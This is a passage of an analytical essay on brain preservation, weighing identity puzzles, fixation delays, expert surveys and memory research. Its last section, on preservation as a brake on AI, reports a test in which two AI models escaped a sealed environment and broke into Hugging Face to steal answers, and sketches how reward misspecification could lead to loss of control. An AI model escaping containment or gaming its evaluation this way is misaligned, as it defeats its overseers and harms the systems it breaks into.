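Greenberg pressed him on which emulation would be the original person if one scan could produce ten. Zeleznikow-Johnston said they all would be, until their memories and personalities had diverged far enough. He called this "really weird", but thinks it is no worse in principle than counting someone as the same person in different rooms at different times. His answer strains the ordinary idea of identity, because two emulations in separate rooms could each feel a pain that the other did not. Some philosophers avoid this difficulty by saying that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, even where it falls short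 of strict identity.

Greenberg then imagined someone whose brain receives preservatives and, five minutes later, an antidote. He said that this person has surely survived, whereas accepting an emulation as the same person takes further philosophical steps. Zeleznikow-Johnston had just said that a biologically revived version and an emulation would have equal claims to be him. He withdrew this and agreed that the biological version was more certain to be him, though he still gives both high odds.

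He told Salon that an emulation would probably be conscious, because he leans towards functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what its parts do, not what they are made of. But he told Greenberg that consciousness scientists disagree broadly about this and that he is much more confident about identity. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch pointed out in the same Salon article that, under most theories, consciousness would return if a preserved brain itself were revived. The copy objection therefore applies to emulation, not to preservation as such. It is still a problem for his case because ASC, the method with the best evidence of preserved structure, also makes emulation the more likely means of revival.

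### At a real deathbed

The rabbit in the prize experiment was alive when the fixative reached its brain. For a dying person, preservation would usually have to wait until legal death, and possibly until a team arrived. Blood flow may have been failing for hours by then, and the brain starts to break down soon after blood flow stops. Starting the procedure earlier would make it the cause of death, which only a law on assisted dying could permit.

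*Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2026) describes work on human brains in much less favourable conditions, from three donors who had been dead for 46 to 117 hours. The team soaked the brains in fixative and then in increasingly strong cryoprotectant, instead of pumping the solutions through the blood vessels. CT scans showed that the cryoprotectant took about nine months to spread throughout the brains. They checked for microscopic damage in dog tissue. In a first trial, the tissue didn't soak for long enough and ice left artifacts in the white matter, but a slower protocol preserved the cells' structure.

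Those dogs were given fixative 20 to 90 minutes after death, so the microscopy doesn't show what a delay of two to five days had done to the human brains. The study was also designed for research brain banks, which don't need to preserve a person's memories, and the team stored its dog samples at only −20°C. Still, it suggests that cryoprotection can be done slowly once a brain is fixed, and that the urgent step is fixation.

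Zeleznikow-Johnston shares the worry about delay. He has not signed up with the older cryonics organisations, partly because he has doubts about how they manage people before preservation begins. He told Greenberg that if he received a terminal diagnosis tomorrow, he would probably go to a fixation-based provider such as Oregon Brain Preservation or Nectome.

### Is more life worth wanting?

Zeleznikow-Johnston calls the common view that death gives life its meaning "palliative philosophy", a comfort for people who can do nothing about dying. He compares it to the claim, made by some surgeons before the 1840s, that pain helped patients heal. A few surgeons kept opposing anaesthesia for years after it arrived.

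The comparison explains why people might believe that death is good even if it isn't, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. He has other arguments for that. One is that 80 years is an arbitrary length for a life. Some whales live for more than 200, and if endings do give life meaning, an ending after 400 years could do so too. Another is that limited time together isn't the reason people enjoy their families. He also points to surveys of hospice patients, about 70% of whom report a strong will to live, which pain and nausea weaken most. The surveys are good evidence that most dying people don't want to die yet, but weaker evidence about whether they would want to wake a century later, perhaps without anyone they knew.

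Bair wondered whether someone would remain the same person over a thousand years if they kept forgetting earlier centuries. Zeleznikow-Johnston agreed that life extension would fail if it erased old memories, and said that future medicine would have to prevent this. His definition of death commits him to this view. He wants to abolish only involuntary death, which he regards as the complete loss of a person's autonomy, and he would let people die if they no longer wanted to live.

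Johnson also asked whether preservation would be only for the rich. Zeleznikow-Johnston estimates that at scale the procedure would cost about $10,000, plus a few hundred to $1,000 a year for storage. He compares this with the $50,000 to $100,000 that the American health system accepts for each additional year of healthy life. The comparison depends heavily on the odds of revival. A century of storage at $1,000 a year would bring the total to $110,000. With a 10% chance of revival and ten healthy years after it, the expected gain is one year for $110,000, slightly above that range. With fifty healthy years, the cost would fall to $22,000 per expected year. Neither figure includes the cost of revival, which nobody can estimate.

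Future people would have to pay for revivals and make room for the revived. On overpopulation, he notes that birth rates are falling and farms are becoming more productive. He takes seriously the risk that wealth would build up among the very old, but considers it more manageable than millions of involuntary deaths a year. The book's title expresses his hope that people in a flourishing future would revive their ancestors out of gratitude. But general gratitude to earlier generations may not lead anyone to pay to revive a particular stranger.

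Moral theories also differ on how much revival is worth. Total utilitarianism adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so a happy year counts the same whether it goes to a revived person or a new one. If creating new people were cheaper than reviving people, the theory would favour creating new ones. Person-affecting utilitarianism counts benefits only to people who exist or will exist anyway, so a new birth can't make up for a death. His appeal to what dying people want fits better with the person-affecting view.

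### In the press

Newspapers and magazines have tended to overstate the idea. Segalov (2024), in *With brain preservation, nobody has to die*, introduced Zeleznikow-Johnston to *Observer* readers as a neuroscientist who believes life could be eternal. Salon said in its headline that scientists want to upload the brain "so we can live forever". The Salon article is the most critical of the early pieces, but Shepherd, Skrbina and Roelofs had not been able to read the book and were responding to a summary of its premise.

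The podcast hosts had more time to argue with him. Greenberg agreed that death is bad but thinks no current theory of mind is good enough to settle whether an emulation would be the same person. Bair and Johnson said they are comfortable with death and don't regard a patient's death as a failure, but Bair admitted that if he could leave paradise whenever he chose, he would probably keep putting it off. Shermer discussed the book in Skeptic's *What if Death Isn't the End?* in January 2025, but he was not a neutral host because he was an adviser to the Brain Preservation Foundation.

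Some neuroscientists had rejected the idea long before the book. Michael Hendricks of McGill University wrote in 2015 that reviving or simulating people was an "abjectly false hope", and certainly impossible with the frozen tissue that cryonics offers. Zeleznikow-Johnston partly agrees, and told Salon's readers that cryonics was "unscientific", but he thinks fixation has improved the prospects.

Costandi is more cautious than Hendricks in his October 2026 article for *New Humanist*. He stresses how far connectomics is from mapping a human brain, and the standfirst includes the warning that there is "no guarantee of a 'second life'". But he also asks whether the industry now deserves to be taken seriously, and he cites Zeleznikow-Johnston for a survey in which more than a quarter of American doctors found revival at least somewhat plausible.

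## Do other experts share his confidence, and why does he link preservation to AI risk?

The survey of doctors that Costandi cites is one of two that Zeleznikow-Johnston has led. The other asked neuroscientists about his central premise, that the structure of the brain holds a person's memories. Nobody can yet test revival, so anyone considering preservation has to rely on expert judgement about whether it keeps the necessary information. A prominent 2016 review had claimed a "clear consensus" that particular groups of synapses store memories, but no one had surveyed neuroscientists to check.

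### What neuroscientists think

For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They contacted researchers who had published on engrams (the lasting physical traces of memories in the brain) or on closely related microscopy. They also contacted researchers with abstracts in the booklets of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Of those they reached, 33 engram experts (12.1%) and 279 COSYNE neuroscientists (7.3%) responded. The engram experts received $75 for finishing the survey, and the COSYNE neuroscientists received $20.

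Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, rather than in molecular or subcellular details. But only 45.6% thought anyone could, even in principle, read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its biomolecules, and 32.1% disagreed. Asked what else might be necessary, respondents most often chose recordings of changing brain activity (46.5%). Many neuroscientists thus disagree with Zeleznikow-Johnston, who thinks static structure is enough.

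A majority also said that reading a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. That partly conflicts with the view that molecular details are secondary, although both could be true if connections store the memory and a few molecules indicate how strong each connection is.

The team then asked about aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC) and told respondents to assume the procedure had gone perfectly. The median estimate was a 41% chance that a brain preserved this way would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median doesn't describe a typical opinion.

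The median was 40% for a whole brain emulation that reproduced the animal's memory behaviour, rising to 62% if researchers had recorded from that animal's brain cells beforehand. The 40% is surprisingly close to the 41% for decoding a few memories, since an emulation needs far more information. Perhaps many respondents think a preserved brain keeps nearly all its memories or none. They may also have been guessing. In the comments, some qualified their views on synaptic storage with phrases such as "wild speculation".

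The engram experts gave a median estimate of 30% for decoding memories, compared with 50% in the COSYNE group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but only 25 experts finished the survey, too few to rule out a real gap. Across the whole sample, self-rated expertise in memory barely correlated with the estimates, and older respondents tended to give somewhat lower ones.

More than nine in ten of the people contacted did not respond. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasm for preservation probably didn't determine who took part. The authors' own interests are harder to discount. Kendziorra is affiliated with the European Biostasis Foundation (biostasis is another name for preservation), and McKenzie works at Oregon Brain Preservation, one of the providers Zeleznikow-Johnston said he might use. Zeleznikow-Johnston's book came out within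 weeks of the survey closing. The three wrote the questions and the background information that respondents read first. They have published the full questionnaire, so a team with no stake in the result could repeat the survey.

### When might anyone emulate a brain?

The neuroscientists also estimated when someone would first emulate a member of three species. These were the median answers in 2024:

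| Species | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The date for humans is only approximate because respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150.

Some later forecasts are more optimistic. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026), scientists could recreate a small animal's brain function in the next several years, and human emulation might happen within our lifetime. But recreating function may be easier than meeting the survey's definition of an emulation, which had to behave indistinguishably from the original brain. The McGovern Institute at MIT cites an estimate that just mapping a mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years, whereas mapping the fly brain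 took six.

Cost is another obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the price of mapping falling from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so mapping one would cost about $86 billion even at $1 per neuron. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, current maps also trace the wiring without marking key proteins. Most of the surveyed neuroscientists thought some molecular detail was necessary.

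Automation could bring the dates forward considerably. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that chemically preparing a human brain would take at least several weeks. Beyond that, the speed of scanning depends on how much equipment works in parallel.

### What doctors think

Zeleznikow-Johnston is also first author of the survey of doctors, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), written with the same two colleagues. In October 2025 they questioned 334 US physicians through Sermo, an online community for doctors, and paid them $28 or $43 each. This time the invitation's title named preservation procedures, so doctors with strong feelings about the subject could more easily choose to take part.

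Nearly half of the doctors (47.0%) found it somewhat or very implausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, and 27.9% found it plausible. The doctors also considered an imaginary case. A team preserves an elderly patient with a sound mind within minutes of cardiac arrest, and scans and biopsies show intact structure down to the synapses, including the distribution of key molecules. The doctors' median estimate was a 25.5% chance that the brain still held enough of the information behind memory and personality that revival might one day be technologically possible.

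More of the doctors supported measures to help patients who wanted preservation than found revival plausible. Blood clots that form after the heart stops can block the vessels that preservatives have to flow through, and 70.7% would allow a doctor to prescribe the anticoagulant heparin to a dying patient who wanted to prevent this. At least four in ten of the doctors must therefore have supported heparin without finding revival plausible. For patients who had chosen assisted dying, 44.3% thought it should be legal to begin preservation once the patient was unconscious but before the heart stopped, and 28.8% thought it should not.

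Doctors who were more familiar with preservation gave higher estimates (a correlation of 0.26). Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues say that knowledge may increase confidence, or that people already drawn to life extension may read more about preservation. They also compare the doctors' figure of 25.5% with the 22.0% of patients who survive to hospital admission after resuscitation for a cardiac arrest outside hospital. They concede that the two figures involve different kinds of uncertainty. The resuscitation figure also counts people who lived, while the doctors were guessing about only one of the steps towards revival.

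### Why 25% is not the chance of revival

The Cryonics Society reports the doctors' figure as a 25% chance of eventual revival, and Zeleznikow-Johnston describes it similarly in his essay on AI risk. But even a brain that holds the information has to stay safe until someone develops the technology for revival and uses it on that person.

Suppose that the information survives with a probability of 25%. The other two figures here are invented. Say that a brain which retains the information has a 60% chance of lasting in storage until revival is possible, and that a brain which lasts that long has a 40% chance of revival. The overall chance is then:

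0.25 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.06

The total is 6%. Starting instead from the neuroscientists' 41% gives about 10%, which is generous because they were asked only about some memories. If a delay before fixation reduced the first figure to 10%, the total would be 2.4%.

For the doctors' estimate to yield the double-digit chance of revival that Zeleznikow-Johnston gave Greenberg, storage and revival would have to succeed together at least 40% of the time. That isn't absurd, because the steps depend on one another. Proof that preserved brains keep memories would attract money for better storage and for research on revival. The probability of each later step should therefore assume that the earlier steps have worked, or the total may be too low.

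### Can a memory outlast its synapses?

Experiments provide more direct evidence about the premise than surveys do, and some challenge the idea that memories are simply sets of synapses. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* collects evidence that synapses are impermanent, including findings that the hippocampus replaces most of its dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which many synapses sit, every two weeks. Fruit fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still avoid it after metamorphosis, even though the relevant synapses break down during the process.

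*A computational framework for epigenetic plasticity in memory* offers one explanation. In its simulated network, memories fade as connections decay, but epigenetic changes, which alter how cells use their genes, can compensate. The model shows that this mechanism could work but doesn't establish that brains use it.

If memories depend on epigenetic changes, a wiring map would miss part of them, and the 70.5% who put connections first would be at least partly wrong. Preservation might still work, because Zeleznikow-Johnston counts molecules as part of the brain's structure. He and his colleagues expect ASC to hold nucleic acids and proteins in place across the brain, but nobody has read a memory from those molecules.

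A hibernation experiment adds support for his premise but also complicates it. In *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (2026), Yu-Ju Lin, Kazumasa Tanaka and colleagues put mice into artificial hibernation. Neurons fired about 70% less and more than half the synapses in the hippocampus disappeared, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, yet the mice afterwards remembered as well as before. Large spines were as likely to vanish as small ones, and many grew back in the same places. Clusters of synapses between neurons of the same engram were more likely to survive.

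Tanaka told Live Science in *Memory may not work how we thought* that the architecture of the wider network seemed to matter more than sturdy individual connections. Lin cautioned that the team had found a correlation between the clusters and memory, not a causal link. Natural hibernation seems to spare memories too, since the ground squirrels in *Memory on ice* still knew their way through a maze after nine months.

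If a memory can survive the loss of half the synapses in the hippocampus, a preserved brain might tolerate some damage. But the mice were alive, and their neurons rebuilt many of the lost spines, which a fixed brain can't do. Anyone trying to emulate a brain fixed in the middle of hibernation would have to work out the missing connections from what remained, and nobody has shown that the surviving clusters contain enough information to do that.

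A Korean team found more direct evidence that connections matter. Fear training increased the number and size of synapses between engram cells, as The Asia Business Daily's *IBS Identifies Synaptic Strengthening Between Engram Cells* reported in January 2026. When the researchers blocked protein synthesis once after training, most of the new synapses still formed, but the spines mostly failed to enlarge. The mice recalled the fear less well, though artificially stimulating the engram cells could still bring it back. Repeated blocking prevented both changes and impaired artificial recall too. *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall* reports a similar result with a mixture of two inhibitors.

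This supports the structural premise, but the Korean team intervened just after learning. Their results show what a mouse needs to form a memory it can recall, but are weaker evidence of what maintains an old one. That may be why spine size mattered in their experiment but not in the hibernating mice.

### Preservation as a brake on AI

Zeleznikow-Johnston draws on both surveys in "Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction", an essay for his newsletter Preserving Hope. The essay dates from August 2026 or later, since it opens with a post from that month by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei predicted that curing most human disease would be possible in about 5 to 10 years.

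About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of illness, so bringing cures forward by a year could save more than 60 million lives. That is a serious reason to move as fast as possible in building superintelligent AI, which would be better than people at everything.

He thinks haste is dangerous because developers can't directly specify an AI's goals. They train it to score well on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and it may learn to get the score in ways they never intended. He cites a July 2026 test in which two OpenAI models escaped a sealed environment and broke into the platform Hugging Face to steal the answers. He warns that the same kind of failure in a far more capable system could mean that humans permanently lose control, or that everyone dies.

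People who expect to die anyway may accept that risk. He illustrates this with the simplest case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in February 2026. Without AI, a person has about 40 years left. With a safe superintelligence that keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old, life expectancy is about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that the AI kills everyone, rushing gives the longer expected life whenever:

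(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below about 97%. Zeleznikow-Johnston notes that Bostrom explores the argument without endorsing acceleration as a policy.

He argues that if preservation gave dying people a plausible route to future medicine, they would lose less by waiting, and there would be less pressure to rush AI development. He also finds it odd to expect AI to give us godlike power over biology and yet think a well-preserved brain is beyond saving. Emulating such a brain with AI's help seems to him easier than reversing ageing in a living body. AI's help would make later revival more likely, but it wouldn't make it any more likely that the memories survived, because even a superintelligence couldn't recover information that no longer exists.

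He acknowledges that others had the idea before him, including the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky recommends preservation both to people who want to save the dying and to those who want immortality for themselves. Yudkowsky also says that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they would endanger their families for a chance of a cure.

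Zeleznikow-Johnston doesn't calculate how much difference preservation would make to Bostrom's bet, but the sum can be extended to include it. If q is the chance that, without superintelligence, preservation leads to revival and the same 1,400 years, waiting is worth about 40 + 1,400q years. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to roughly 97% minus q. That is 91% if q is 6%, as in the invented example above, and still 72% even if q is 25%.

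So people who care only about their own lifespan would still accept terrible odds. His case is stronger when the choice is between superintelligence now and a safer version in ten years. Most people alive today would live to see the safer version, and only those who died in the meantime would need preservation.

### Would it slow anyone down?

Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that saving lives gives AI companies a respectable reason for refusing to slow down, and that preservation would weaken it. He thinks money and power are more plausible as the main motives for the race than fear of death, noting that the big companies' leaders are middle-aged. He doesn't consider that a company that lost the life-saving justification could turn to another, such as economic growth or the danger of a rival country winning the race.

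Preservation would also have to become far more popular. Organisations have preserved several hundred people and signed up thousands more, a tiny number compared with the 60 million people who die each year. About half the doctors (49.1%) were comfortable with a patient choosing it, but that doesn't mean they would want it themselves.

He says confidence will grow with the evidence, and that more money would speed this up. He writes that researchers working on the problem expect to decode a memory from a preserved brain within five years, and that emulations of a fly and then a mouse could follow. He doesn't address how tight the timing is. If Amodei is right about cures in 5 to 10 years, the most persuasive evidence for preservation might arrive after the decisions it was supposed to influence.

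Preservation wouldn't protect anyone from the catastrophe itself either, a point the essay doesn't discuss. If an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to maintain the storage or revive the people in it. This could even help his argument, since people who expected to be in storage for a century would have a personal reason to care how safely others built AI after their deaths.

A different objection is to emulation research itself. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a finished human emulation would be very helpful, but partial progress towards one would probably make AI more capable and so add to the danger. Preserving brains and checking their quality doesn't require emulation research, but Zeleznikow-Johnston is counting on emulations of a fly or a mouse to make revival believable.
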